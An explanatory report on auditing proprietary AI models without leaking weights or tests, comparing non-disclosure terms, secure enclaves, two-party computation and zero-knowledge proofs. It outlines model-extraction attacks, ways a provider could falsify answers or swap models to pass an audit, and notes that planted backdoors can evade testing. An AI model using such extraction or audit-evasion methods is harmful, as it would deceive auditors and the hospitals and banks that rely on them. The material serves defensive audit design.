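A provider that keeps its weights on its own computers can still lose them through the model's answers. Take a very simple fraud model, whose raw score is a constant plus a weight times each field. The auditor does not know the numbers and sends three payments:

| Amount | New device? | Raw score |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | No | −4.0 |
| $100 | No | −3.8 |
| $0 | Yes | −2.5 |

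The constant is therefore −4.0, each $100 adds 0.2, and a new device adds 1.5. Recovering a model of this kind with 20 fields takes 21 queries. If the service uses the standard logistic function to convert the raw score to a number s between 0 and 1, the auditor can recover the raw score by computing ln(s/(1 − s)). *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) calls this an equation-solving attack. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (2026) shows that a small number of targeted queries can recover a linear model's exact parameters.

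Neural networks are harder to recover exactly, so attackers usually train a copy on the model's outputs. In *Assessing Risk of Stealing Proprietary Models for Medical Imaging Tasks*, Raj, Swaika and colleagues (2025) did this to two medical classifiers, one for gallbladder cancer and one for COVID-19, with few queries and none of the original training data. They also trained the copies on images they had never sent to the model, so a provider cannot judge how good a copy is just by counting queries.

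The quality of the copy depends on the attack method and the query images. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the attack in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* produced a copy with 81.58% accuracy from 5,000 queries. An earlier method with the same number of queries reached 12.57%, little better than guessing. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports an attack on a classifier of colon-tissue images that used unsuitable query images, including everyday photographs. The copies reached 37.06% accuracy when the attacker saw scores and 40.15% when the attacker saw only labels, so hiding the scores gave no protection. Both results are well above guessing, but the copies would make poor products.

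An audit can easily exceed these query budgets. A label-only attack on 1,000 X-rays takes about five million queries. Because these are all variations on the same 1,000 images, they are probably less useful for training a copy of the model than five million varied queries would be. A competitor could still use the auditor's log of queries and answers, so any agreement with the provider should say who keeps the log and when they delete it.

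Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, try to limit the leak by having the model's owner return only the difference between two decisions. Their audit measures a fairness gap, for instance between two groups of loan applicants. The auditor draws applicants from a pool of records and submits them in pairs, one from each group. The owner returns 1 if the model approves only the first applicant, −1 if it approves only the second, and 0 if it treats them alike. The average of these answers equals the gap.

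They measure the leak in bits. If the auditor knows that the model is one of 1,000 candidates, and only 20 still fit the answers after some queries, the leak is log₂(1,000/20), or about 5.64 bits. They also prove that deciding whether a limited set of these queries can identify every candidate is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all cases.

The protection is limited. An answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions, and if approval rates are 60% and 40% and pairs are matched at random, 52% of answers will be 1 or −1. The hardness result also covers only exact identification in the worst case, and a thief may be content with an approximate copy. An owner with a say in what goes into the pool could leave out the most revealing records, but also the ones its model handles badly.

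A fixed pool suits a fairness audit better than a robustness audit, because an attack builds each new input from the previous answer. The idea of releasing less information applies to both. Reporting only that 850 of 1,000 X-rays withstood the attack reveals at most about 10 bits, because there are 1,001 possible totals, whereas listing the result for each image could reveal up to 1,000 bits. To release only the total, someone has to run the attack where the other parties cannot see it, and the arrangements below differ mainly in who or what runs it.

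### Non-disclosure terms and inspection on site

In the simplest arrangement, the provider gives the auditor the weights, the hospital supplies the X-rays, and the auditor signs a contract promising both of them not to copy or disclose anything. The contract can deter leaks, but it cannot make leaked material confidential again. It also needs careful wording, because a ban on disclosing "any information about the model" could stop the auditor from telling the hospital that the model failed.

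If the auditor works at the provider's offices instead, the weights can stay there. The usual weakness is that the tests then run on the provider's computers, where its staff could copy the tests. Bucknall and colleagues find the same weakness in several proposals for secure access. In one, the model's owner has to read and approve all of the auditor's code before it runs.

If the model is as small as an X-ray classifier, the two sides could avoid this problem inexpensively by using a computer with no network connection. The auditor could bring the computer, the provider's engineer could load the weights, and the auditor could load the X-rays. After the run, both would write down the total and watch the disk being destroyed. Each side has to trust that the other did not tamper with the machine or hide a second copy. A neutral intermediary could run the test instead, as Bucknall and colleagues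 also suggest, though they expect owners to resist giving up control.

The documented cases come from developers of large general models. Embedded evaluators can follow up on what they find, unlike visitors with a fixed list of questions, such as the three researchers at OpenAI's offices. The developer can also watch embedded evaluators more easily.

Letting a model's owner see the auditor's tests has some advantages. Bucknall and colleagues quote Anthropic on an early audit of one of its models by ARC, an evaluation group now called METR. When Anthropic's staff read the final report, they realised that they could have helped ARC find more worrying behaviour if they had known its approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an owner can provide most of this help without seeing the tests, by giving the evaluator more access and information. This is probably true for robustness, because an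 auditor who knows how a defence works can adapt the attack to it without showing the provider any test images.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave replaces the trusted person with a processor. It is a hardware-isolated part of a computer that runs agreed code on data which the computer's operator cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built an audit system on Amazon's version, AWS Nitro Enclaves. With the triage model, an audit would work like this:

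1. The enclave starts from a published software image and creates a pair of keys, one public and one secret.
2. The hardware signs an attestation, a statement that contains the public key and a fingerprint of the software that is running. The signing key belongs to the hardware's maker, and nobody can extract it.
3. The provider and the auditor each check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of the published software. The provider then encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can read them, and the auditor does the same with the attack code and the X-rays.
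4. The enclave decrypts everything, runs the attack and outputs a single result, such as "850 of 1,000".
5. It publishes a second attestation that ties the result to fingerprints of the model, the code and the X-rays.

The provider never sees the tests, the auditor never sees the weights, and Amazon's staff see neither. In the published protocol, two parties supply data. A hospital could become a third by encrypting its X-rays so that only the enclave can decrypt them. This would also hide the images from the auditor, who then could not check whether they were suitable or correctly labelled.

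Schnabl and colleagues tested the system on Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, using 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics processor and little memory, so they compressed the weights to four bits each. The results show what this cost:

| | Enclave | Same number of processor cores, no enclave | Graphics processor, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
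| Words or word-pieces per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on a general-knowledge test | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times matches the middle column, which has no enclave. Most of the extra cost comes from using an ordinary processor, and the enclave roughly doubles the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect that a graphics processor with enclave support could reduce the total to about five times the cost of the graphics processor alone.

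None of their benchmarks was a robustness attack, but an enclave that holds the weights can compute gradients as well as answers. The attack on 1,000 X-rays needs 20,000 gradient calculations. If each took a second, the run would last about five and a half hours and cost around $2 at the enclave's price of $0.38 an hour. An X-ray classifier is also small enough to fit in the enclave without compression. Compression changes the model, so a robustness result for the compressed version may not hold for the original.

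The parties have to trust the maker of the hardware. In the prototype that is Amazon, which also runs the cloud service. Schnabl and colleagues cite published attacks on several makers' enclaves, including one from 2025 that tricks the processor about where data sits in memory. Because the attestation includes the software version, the parties can refuse versions with known faults, but this does not protect weights already stolen. The parties could run the audit on hardware from several makers and believe the result if they trust at least one of the makers, but a breach of any one machine could then expose the secrets.

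The auditor's code also poses a risk to the provider, which cannot read it. Malicious code could hide a few of the model's weights in the digits of a result such as 85.0317264%. Rounding the output to a whole number of X-rays largely prevents this.

An attestation proves that particular code ran on a particular model, but not that the code was a good test. If the auditor had loaded only AutoAttack to test Yu and colleagues' dummy-class defence, the enclave would have signed a robust accuracy figure that was far too high. Someone competent still has to read the attack code, and the provider has to explain its defence.

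### Secure two-party computation

With secure two-party computation, no machine ever holds both the model's weights and the X-ray. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (Song, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents SecureCROWN, a system that uses this technique to run CROWN, a method for proving that no permitted change to an input alters the model's answer.

A confidential audit can rely on secret sharing, which splits each private number into two shares, one for each party. Suppose the provider has a weight of 7, the hospital has a pixel value of 5, and both keep only the last two digits of every result. The provider picks a random number, 62, and sends the hospital 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which ends in 07. The hospital splits its 5 into 88 and 17, which add up to 105, and sends the provider 88. Each share on its own is a random number. To add the secrets, each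 party adds the shares it holds. The provider gets 62 + 88 = 150, which becomes 50, and the hospital gets 45 + 17 = 62. Together these make 112, which becomes 12, the sum of 7 and 5.

Multiplication needs help from a dealer, who picks two random numbers a and b, multiplies them, and gives each party one share of each:

| Number | Provider's share | Hospital's share |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, 7 | 62 | 45 |
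| Pixel, 5 | 88 | 17 |
| a = 3 | 40 | 63 |
| b = 9 | 71 | 38 |
| a × b = 27 | 55 | 72 |

The parties subtract their shares of a from their shares of the weight and reveal the total, e = 7 − 3 = 4. The hospital learns nothing about the weight from e, because it does not know a. They do the same with the pixel and b, which gives d = 5 − 9 = −4, or 96. Each party then adds its share of ab, d times its share of a, and e times its share of b. The provider also adds e × d. The provider gets 4,563, or 63, and the hospital gets 6,272, or 72. These add up to 135, and the last two digits, 35, are the product of the weight and the pixel, 7 × 5.

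SecureCROWN does this with 64-bit numbers for all the weights and pixels. The harder part is choosing the straight lines that replace each ReLU, because the choice depends on whether the range of possible inputs lies above zero, below zero or across it, and that would reveal something about the weights. Song and colleagues use one formula for all three cases. If the range runs from l to u, the slope is

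ReLU(u) / (ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + c),

where c is a very small constant that prevents division by zero. For a range from −0.3 to 0.1, this gives 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. The formula always picks that slope, including for the small network worked through earlier, where 0.25 led to "unknown" and a slope of 0.5 would have certified the input. So SecureCROWN buys its privacy partly by giving up the freedom to try other lines.

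Song and colleagues tested eight networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. Their verdicts matched those of ordinary CROWN in every case. A check took between 0.1 seconds for the smallest network and 200.5 seconds for the largest, which had ten layers of 200 neurons, on a slow connection. Each check of the largest network required the parties to exchange 604 megabytes, and the dealer first had to generate 31 gigabytes of random numbers, which the parties can use only once. Checking a thousand images one after another on that network would therefore take about 2.3 days and use 31 terabytes of random numbers.

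The certificates also covered only very small changes. With a limit of 0.001, about a quarter of a grey level if pixels run from 0 to 1, the largest network was certified on 28 of 52 photographs. The hospital's claim allows changes of up to four grey levels. CROWN has this weakness on networks that were not trained for certification, and the encryption did not cause it.

The privacy guarantee depends on several assumptions, most importantly that both parties follow the protocol, even if they try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. This is a strange assumption for an audit, which the hospital is paying for partly because it does not want to take the provider's word, though it may be reasonable for two hospitals that cooperate on research. Song and colleagues ran the same calculation in general-purpose software to estimate how much time and traffic protection against cheating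 would add. Protection raised the time for one check from 183 to 586 seconds, and the traffic from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. Their own specialised version, without protection, took 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes on the same network, so a specialised version with protection might be practical, but nobody has built one. Even a protected version would not stop a provider from entering the weights of a more robust model than the one it sells.

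The dealer must not collude with either side. If the dealer told the hospital that a is 3, the hospital could add the published 4 to get the weight. Trusted hardware could act as the dealer, or the two parties could generate the numbers together, though this would take more computing resources. The network's design is public, and the system handles only fully connected ReLU networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the previous layer.

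The provider should also limit the number of checks. The hospital learns the exact lower bound on the margin as well as the verdict. It also chooses the size of the permitted change, and the provider cannot see what size it chose. If the hospital chose a size close to zero, the bound would almost equal the difference between two of the model's scores, which would be useful to someone copying the model.

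Song and colleagues accept that a verdict could in principle also be wrong when the margin is very close to zero, because the small constant c shifts the lines slightly. They saw no such error, even with a constant 1,000 times larger. A cautious auditor could require the bound to exceed a small positive number instead of zero.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is useful when the hospital does not trust the provider. The provider does the whole calculation alone and then proves that it did so correctly, without revealing the model's weights. It first publishes a commitment, a cryptographic value that fixes the weights without revealing them, so that it cannot change them during the proof.

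Two systems from 2024 apply related ideas to audits in general. With ZKAudit, a provider commits to its training data and weights, proves that the training produced those weights, and then proves that its answers to an auditor's questions are correct. Arc instead uses secure multiparty computation, with commitments that link a model's training, predictions and audit. Bucknall and colleagues object that proposals such as ZKAudit protect only the model, because the provider sees the whole audit.

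PANDA, the system in Zhong and colleagues' *Certified but Private*, applies zero-knowledge proofs to robustness. The provider and the auditor agree on an X-ray, a limit on how much it can be altered and the claim to be proved. The provider runs CROWN privately and commits to the weights and all the intermediate results. It then proves that each step follows from the one before.

The auditor can check the calculation without repeating it. PANDA encodes tables of numbers as polynomials, and two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. Two different straight lines, for instance, cross at most once. If the provider's line differs from the correct one and the auditor compares them at one of a billion points chosen at random, the chance that they match is at most one in a billion. The auditor is therefore almost certain to catch a false step anywhere in the calculation.

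Zhong and colleagues also save work by proving only that the result of a search is valid. CROWN may try many lines before it finds a good pair for a neuron, but the provider can run this search privately and prove only that the final lines stay above and below the curve. For a ReLU, the upper line only has to meet the curve at both ends of the range. With a range from −0.3 to 0.1, it must equal 0 at the left end and 0.1 at the right. Because a ReLU bends upwards, this line cannot fall below it between those points. Smooth curves need checks at up to four points. The provider can also use whichever lower slope gives the tightest bound, which SecureCROWN's single formula does not allow.

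| Network | Time to prove | Time to check | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers of 20 neurons | 23 seconds | 1 second | 3 MB |
| Medical questions, high or low risk, 2 layers of 128 | 23 seconds | 0.8 seconds | 3 MB |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024, ReLU | 226 seconds | 10 seconds | 17 MB |
| Digits, 4 layers of 1,024, smooth curve (tanh) | 334 seconds | 14 seconds | 32 MB |

The two large networks have 2.9 million parameters each, while an earlier system for similar proofs could handle networks with only about 100 parameters. Ordinary CROWN takes less than half a second on the same networks, so privacy makes the provider's work several hundred times slower. With the ReLU network, 1,000 images would take about 63 hours on one processor core, or 38 minutes on 100 cores.

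Zhong and colleagues measured those times using versions of the cryptographic components that are not zero-knowledge. The program they timed proves that the calculation is correct but does not fully hide the weights, which a provider would want hidden. They estimate, plausibly, that the private versions would lengthen the proof by a small constant factor, so "five minutes" is only an estimate for a private system.

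PANDA also works with rounded numbers, so the proof applies to a rounded copy of the network. Zhong and colleagues tested it only on images that ordinary CROWN had certified, and it certified all of them. These tests could not show whether rounding ever leads PANDA to certify an image that CROWN would not. Zhong and colleagues have not proved that this cannot happen, and they mention a concurrent system, Azkaban, that does have such a guarantee but produces slower and larger proofs.

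With SecureCROWN, the provider learns neither the X-ray nor the limit, and the hospital learns no weights. However, a party that breaks the protocol's rules can corrupt the result, and the result is convincing only to the two parties that took part. PANDA's proof is reliable even if the provider is dishonest, and anyone can check it, including a regulator or another hospital, but everyone who checks it can see the test image.

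The hospital could avoid publishing its patients' X-rays by using images from a public collection, though these may not resemble its own. If the provider knows the test images, it could also train on them. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the images after the provider has committed to its weights.

### Whether the methods fit purchased models

Many chest X-ray classifiers start from public networks such as DenseNet-121, with about 8 million parameters, or ResNet-50, with about 25 million. PANDA's largest network has 2.9 million, and SecureCROWN's largest has about 0.94 million, judging by its layer sizes. By parameter count, the gap looks small enough to close with a few years of progress.

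Parameter counts understate the difference in scale, however, because X-ray classifiers are convolutional and apply the same few weights at thousands of positions in an image. The first layer of ResNet-50 produces about 800,000 numbers from a 224 × 224 image, while each hidden layer of PANDA's largest network produces 1,024. For fully connected networks, CROWN's computation grows with the cube of the layer width, so doubling the width multiplies it by eight. Methods that exploit the regular structure of convolutions would greatly reduce this computation, but neither paper tests one, and the district hospital could not use either system on its triage model today.

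The cryptographic methods might be more practical for the bank, because a neural network that scores payments from a few dozen fields can be small. PANDA took 37 seconds to prove a result for a network with three layers of 64 neurons. Its published claims use the same limit on changes for every input, so the bank would need a version with a separate limit for each field, set to zero for fields a thief cannot change. If the fraud model is a collection of decision trees, as many are, neither system applies. An enclave could still try all 240,000 combinations available to a thief, because it will run any program that fits in its memory. For the same reason, an enclave could test the hospital's letter-summarising assistant, which is far too large for the cryptographic methods.

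For now, the practical options for a white-box audit are an enclave and a supervised test on an isolated computer. The isolated computer is easier for a small provider to understand, but the enclave is better when the parties expect to repeat the audit after every update.

| Arrangement | What it hides, and from whom | What the parties must trust | Largest model shown | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
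| Non-disclosure terms and on-site inspection | Whatever the contract covers, from outsiders; the provider may see the tests | The people involved, and the courts | No technical limit | Staff time; six days for three researchers at OpenAI |
| Secure enclave (Schnabl and colleagues) | Weights from the auditor; tests from the provider; both from the cloud company | The hardware's maker and the published software | 8 billion parameters, compressed to 4 bits each | $5.80 per 100,000 words or word-pieces, against $0.12 on a graphics processor |
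| Secure two-party computation (Song and colleagues) | Weights from the hospital; X-ray and limit from the provider | Both parties to follow the protocol, and the dealer not to collude | About 0.94 million parameters, fully connected | 0.1 to 200.5 seconds and up to 604 MB per check, plus up to 31 GB of the dealer's numbers |
| Zero-knowledge proof (Zhong and colleagues) | Weights from everyone; the test image stays open | The cryptography, and the effect of rounding | 2.9 million parameters, fully connected | 226 to 334 seconds to prove and 10 to 14 to check, before the cost of full privacy |

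## Whether the audited model is the one in service

An audit in an enclave covers the weights the provider loads, which may not be the ones that score the bank's payments. The provider may recognise the auditor's queries and falsify the answers, or it may submit one version for the audit and sell another. It may also submit the right version and update it in good faith a month later, so that the audit describes a model no longer in use.

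### Falsified answers

Like Volkswagen, Meta has prepared for its inspectors. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report that Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the advertisements on its platforms. Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators searched for, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found, instead of filtering out scams systematically.

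A company that hosts a model has a similar opportunity, because it sees every query. Godinot and colleagues assume that the company can override any of the model's answers without retraining it, and they calculate how many overrides it needs to pass a fairness audit. Suppose the auditor sends 400 loan applications, 200 from each of two groups, and allows a gap of 0.05 between their approval rates. The model's real gap is 0.06. Changing one rejection to an approval in the group with the lower approval rate raises that rate by 1/200, or 0.005, so two changes are enough to pass. If that group had 40 applications, one change would be enough.

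To catch this, the auditor can include verification queries, whose true answers it already knows. (Godinot and colleagues call them canaries, but they have nothing to do with training canaries.) If the provider changes m of the n answers and the auditor has included k verification queries, the chance that at least one of them exposes a change is

1 − (1 − qm/n)ᵏ.

Here q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a verification query. With two changes among 400 answers, 20 verification queries and a provider that never recognises them (q = 1), the auditor catches the provider only 9.5% of the time. With 40 changes, this rises to 88%. To reach 88% with two changes, the auditor would need about 420 verification queries, more than the whole audit contains.

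The auditor also needs the true answers to the queries. Godinot and colleagues suggest asking people to label the queries, or sending them to the provider's public service. The public service is the better source for this purpose because it returns what the model in service actually answers, while a human label shows what it should have answered. The bank's auditor could send some payments through the bank's ordinary account a few weeks before the audit, then send them again during it. A provider that searches its logs for repeats might recognise the repeated payments, which would lower q.

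The hospital's auditor avoids most of this problem by testing on the hospital's own server. The product could still contain hidden code meant to recognise a test, but nobody at the provider could respond to particular images.

### Hiding the audit set

Godinot and colleagues propose that the provider answer many more queries than the auditor will use. With the loan applications, it would work like this:

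1. The auditor and the provider agree on a candidate set of 2,000 applications.
2. The provider runs its model on all 2,000 and sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that fixes the answers.
3. The auditor chooses 400 applications at random and retrieves only those answers, without revealing which ones.
4. The auditor computes the gap and checks the verification queries, which are among the 400.

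The third step uses private information retrieval. Suppose the provider's answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them. The provider can do arithmetic on the encrypted numbers without being able to read them, so it multiplies each one by the answer in the same position and adds the results. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can decrypt. One retrieval from a 128-kilobyte database, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond. The auditor learns only the 400 answers it would have received anyway.

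The provider now has to reduce the gap across all 2,000 applications. Bringing it down from 0.06 to 0.05 takes ten changes, since each group has 1,000 members. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so a verification query is no more likely to expose them. But the provider can no longer count on passing, because a random sample of 400 would still exceed the limit about half the time. To be safer, it has to go further below the limit. Godinot and colleagues give a margin that is large enough,

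√(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min),

where δ is the chance of failure the provider will accept and n_min is the size of the smaller group in the sample. For 200 applications per group and δ = 5%, the margin is 0.21. That is more than the whole allowed gap, so the most the provider can do is erase the gap entirely. This takes 60 changes, and 20 verification queries would catch it about 46% of the time.

The experiments used classifiers trained on three public datasets, with seven combinations of dataset and protected group. In each, a provider wanted to hide half of its gap. Godinot and colleagues calculated how many answers it would have to change and put that number into the detection formula, so no real provider tried to cheat. These are three of the results, for 20 verification queries:

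| Model and groups compared | Changes, ordinary audit | Changes, hidden audit set | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending risk, by race | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 36.5% | 60.1% |
| Credit-card default, by gender | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 8.6% | 16.6% |
| Hate speech, by language | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 0.6% | 1.1% |

Hiding the audit set roughly doubled the chance of detection in most cases, but much of that increase comes from the experiment's set-up. In all seven combinations the safety margin was larger than the allowed gap, so the provider had to erase its whole gap when the audit set was hidden, but only half of it in an ordinary audit. The benefit would be greater against a provider just over the limit and smaller against one far over it. For the hate-speech model, which had a gap of only 0.008, even 50 verification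 queries raised detection only from 1.5% to 2.8%.

All of this assumes an honest auditor. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that cheats by colluding with an auditor. If the bank's auditor told the provider which queries were for verification, q and the chance of detection would both be zero.

### What changes in a robustness audit

None of these experiments involved adversarial attacks, so how well the method would work in a robustness audit can only be inferred. The detection formula should apply to any fixed list of altered inputs. If the triage model withstands attack on only 800 of 1,000 X-rays, a provider that claimed 850 would have to change 50 answers to match its claim. Twenty verification queries would detect this about 64% of the time.

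Most strong black-box attacks have no fixed list, however, because each query depends on the previous answer. Fifty queries with two possible outcomes each can produce more than a million billion sequences of answers, so the provider cannot label every possible query in advance. The provider can also tell from the near-duplicate queries that an audit is under way. A dishonest provider could then keep returning the answer for the original image, and the auditor would conclude that the attack had failed.

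Alterations computed beforehand fit better. The auditor could run projected gradient descent on a substitute model, or on the real weights in an enclave, and add only the final version of each altered X-ray to the candidate set, among unaltered ones. The provider might still identify some of the altered images, but it would not know which images the auditor will retrieve. If the auditor used a substitute model, the audit may overstate robustness.

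The bank's audit can combine an adaptive attack with a hidden audit set. A thief can choose among only 240,000 combinations for each payment, so the provider could label every one. The auditor could then simulate the thief's attack by privately retrieving one label at a time, using each to choose the next combination, and stopping after 50 attempts. The provider would not learn which combinations the auditor tried.

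### One version audited, another sold

The hospital can check the version by comparing hashes, which act as file fingerprints. The auditor hashes the model file, image-resizing software and settings it tested, and the hospital's IT staff hash the same items on the live server. The bank has no file to check, so it has to rely on the provider's answers or on cryptography.

Canim, Kundu and Payne (2019), in *Methods for Accountability in Machine Learning Inference Services*, proposed comparing answers to detect fraud, mainly by intermediaries, such as a company that charges for an expensive supplier's classifier but secretly runs a cheap one. If the supplier publishes its seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, a customer can set up an identical copy with the supplier and send the same inputs to both companies. Any difference in the answers counts as evidence of fraud. If the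 supplier's model is a black box with no published seed, the customer can only compare accuracy on labelled inputs, which takes more queries and gives a less certain result.

This could help the bank if its fraud-score provider claims to use another company's device-recognition service. It does not help if the device-recognition company is dishonest, because both sets of answers might come from the wrong model. Canim and colleagues suggest that customers in that position measure accuracy and robustness directly.

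Recent evidence of substitution comes from studies of companies that resell access to language models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) found substitution "widespread among the audited endpoints" of unofficial resellers, and *KBF* (2026) flagged 7 of 28 reseller services as inconsistent with the official model. These figures are a poor guide to medical suppliers, because an unofficial reseller probably has less to lose than a company with a hospital contract. But the hospital's letter-summarising assistant may well reach its language model through an intermediary, and the hospital should ask which one.

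Substitution is harder to detect when only some requests go to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls this dilution. Suppose a provider diverts 15% of the bank's payments to a model whose decision differs from the advertised model's on one payment in ten. Only 1.5% of all decisions would then differ, and the bank would need about 200 verification queries to have a 95% chance of seeing a difference.

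A mismatch does not prove fraud, because an honest company may run the right model under different settings from the auditor's (*API-TAIL*, 2026). In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several output-based checks against compressed models and random substitution, and discussed enclaves as a possible way to prove which model is running.

### Commitments and spot checks

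A commitment ties the provider to one set of weights. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an insurer whose claims model has passed an audit. The insurer publishes a commitment to that model, then sends each customer a zero-knowledge proof that the committed model produced the decision on their claim.

Luck and colleagues show that a provider who knows the test data before committing to a model can pass an audit with one that performs badly on other data. In one case the model scored over 99% on the audit data and under 30% on fresh data from the same source. The commitment doesn't prevent this, because the provider does deploy the model it submitted. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found that six were at least partly vulnerable.

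Their remedy is for the provider to commit to a model before the auditor draws the test data. They prove that this limits the chance of an inaccurate model passing, even if the provider is dishonest. Suppose the provider claims an error rate of at most 15%, and the auditor passes the model if it gets no more than 17% of 10,000 fresh examples wrong. A model with a true error rate above 19% would pass less than one time in a thousand.

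Proving every answer is slow. For the image classifier ResNet-50, one proof takes about 333 seconds by the estimate of Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*. Their system replaces these proofs with a later spot check:

1. The provider commits to a model and proves that it meets a fairness limit on a set of calibration data.
2. For each real query, the customer and the provider sign what they send, so that neither can deny it later. The customer also sends the auditor a hash of the query and answer, which reveals neither.
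3. At audit time, the provider proves that its recorded answers meet the fairness limit. The auditor picks a random sample from each group, and the provider proves that the committed model produced those answers and that the records match the customers' hashes.

The provider does not know, when it answers a customer, whether the auditor will check that answer. If cheating changes the measured fairness gap by ε and the auditor checks ν answers from each group, the provider escapes detection with a probability of at most (1 − ε/2)^ν. With 3,800 answers from each group and ε = 0.01, this upper limit is about five in a billion.

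Franzese and colleagues timed the system on a laptop. Answering a query took about 0.23 seconds, and checking 7,600 answers from a simple statistical model took about 83 minutes. For a million answers from ResNet-50, they estimate that all the offline work would take about 70 days, whereas producing a proof with every answer would take more than ten years.

OATH was built for fairness audits, but its check that an answer came from the committed model can be used separately. An auditor who only wanted to confirm which version was in service could check 300 random answers. If all of them passed, the auditor could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the service's answers differed from the audited model's. Checking 300 answers from ResNet-50 would take about 28 hours. Zhong and colleagues' robustness proofs are also about committed weights, so a single commitment could in principle link a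 robustness proof to the answers customers receive.

The system relies on the provider, auditor and customers not colluding, and on nobody inventing fake customers. The bank would have to send the hashes itself. Relying on the bank is reasonable while it wants to catch a dishonest provider, but less so if the bank and the provider both want to hide a failure from a regulator.

An enclave can also show that the live service uses the audited model, if the provider runs the service inside one. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, the enclave compares the fingerprint of the weights with the one in the published audit and stops if they differ. This check also catches honest mistakes, such as an engineer installing the wrong version. If the fingerprints match, the enclave attaches a signed statement to each answer, linking it to the query, the model and the audit result. A customer could keep the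 statement as evidence in a later dispute.

These methods show only that the model in service is the one that was audited. Theoretical work shows that testing cannot find some planted backdoors, so a provider could deploy an audited model unchanged when it had a backdoor from the start.

### When an update makes the audit stale

Updates are often good for the buyer. A fraud model that never changes gives thieves time to learn its weaknesses, and an X-ray model may need correction after a hospital reports errors. But an audit of version 4.2 gives little information about the robustness of version 4.3. Godinot and colleagues mention a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook during which the algorithm changed without notice. Even researchers studying a system may therefore not know which version they measured.

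A fingerprint shows that a file has changed but not whether the change matters, since altering one weight out of millions produces a completely different hash. The buyer and the auditor therefore need to agree in advance which changes call for which tests. For the hospital and the bank, the list might be:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model | Accuracy tests and attacks, with fresh data |
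| The provider compresses the model to run faster | Accuracy tests and a smaller set of attacks |
| The bank raises its blocking threshold from 0.9 to 0.95 | Attacks on the score and the bank's rules together |
| The hospital buys a new X-ray machine | Accuracy tests and attacks on the new machine's images |
| Researchers publish a stronger attack | That attack, on the current version |
| The provider redesigns the screen that displays results | Nothing on the model, if its fingerprint is unchanged |

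Re-running the old altered X-rays after retraining is not enough, because the auditor computed them against the old weights. The new version may resist them but still fail on X-rays altered using its own weights. Luck and colleagues also warn against reusing test data that the provider has seen.

The hospital can run out of fresh data. If it takes 50,000 X-rays a year and one in ten is urgent, it has 5,000 urgent images a year, but a full audit of 1,000 urgent X-rays after every monthly update would need 12,000. The warning about reuse applies when the provider learns the test data, so the hospital could reuse images that have never left its own server or an enclave. It could also test a few hundred images after a minor update and save the full audit for major versions.

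A provider that retrains its fraud model every week cannot wait for an auditor each time. It could run an agreed set of attacks on every new version inside an enclave and publish the signed result. The auditor would revise the attacks from time to time. If an update fixes a weakness that thieves are already using, the bank should install it immediately and test it afterwards.

Diaz (2026) reports in *Mayo AI chief* that the Mayo Clinic's chief AI officer found the maintenance costs of clinical AI "far higher" than expected. A district hospital has far less money and fewer specialists than the Mayo Clinic, so it depends more on what the provider does after installation.

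Hospitals and doctors are now discussing what vendors should be accountable for after a system goes live. *'AI is a living organism'* (Dyrda, 2026) covers the views of two hospital informatics chiefs on the subject. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association has assigned separate responsibilities to doctors, developers and healthcare organisations. Service agreements have sometimes promised much less. In 2019, Canim and colleagues found that Google's agreement for its hosted machine-learning service covered matters such as uptime but not accuracy or robustness. Under an agreement like that, a vendor could have released an update that halved a model's robust accuracy without breaching the terms.

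To keep an audit useful, a provider would have to give each version a number, announce updates in advance and say what has changed, including in components from other companies. It would also have to let the auditor test the new version before release, and keep the old one available for a while in case the new one fails. Keeping the old version is easy on the hospital's server. For the bank, the provider would have to run two versions side by side, perhaps for 30 days, and keep fixing security faults in both.

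## What law and contracts allow a buyer to demand

Few laws oblige a provider to number its versions, announce its updates or open its model to an auditor. A buyer needs to know whether the rules require the provider to test for robustness, whether they require an outsider to check the results, and whether they allow the buyer to inspect the model. As of December 2026, banks in the European Union have the strongest inspection rights. Hospitals have to get most of what they want by contract.

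### The robustness duty in the EU's AI Act

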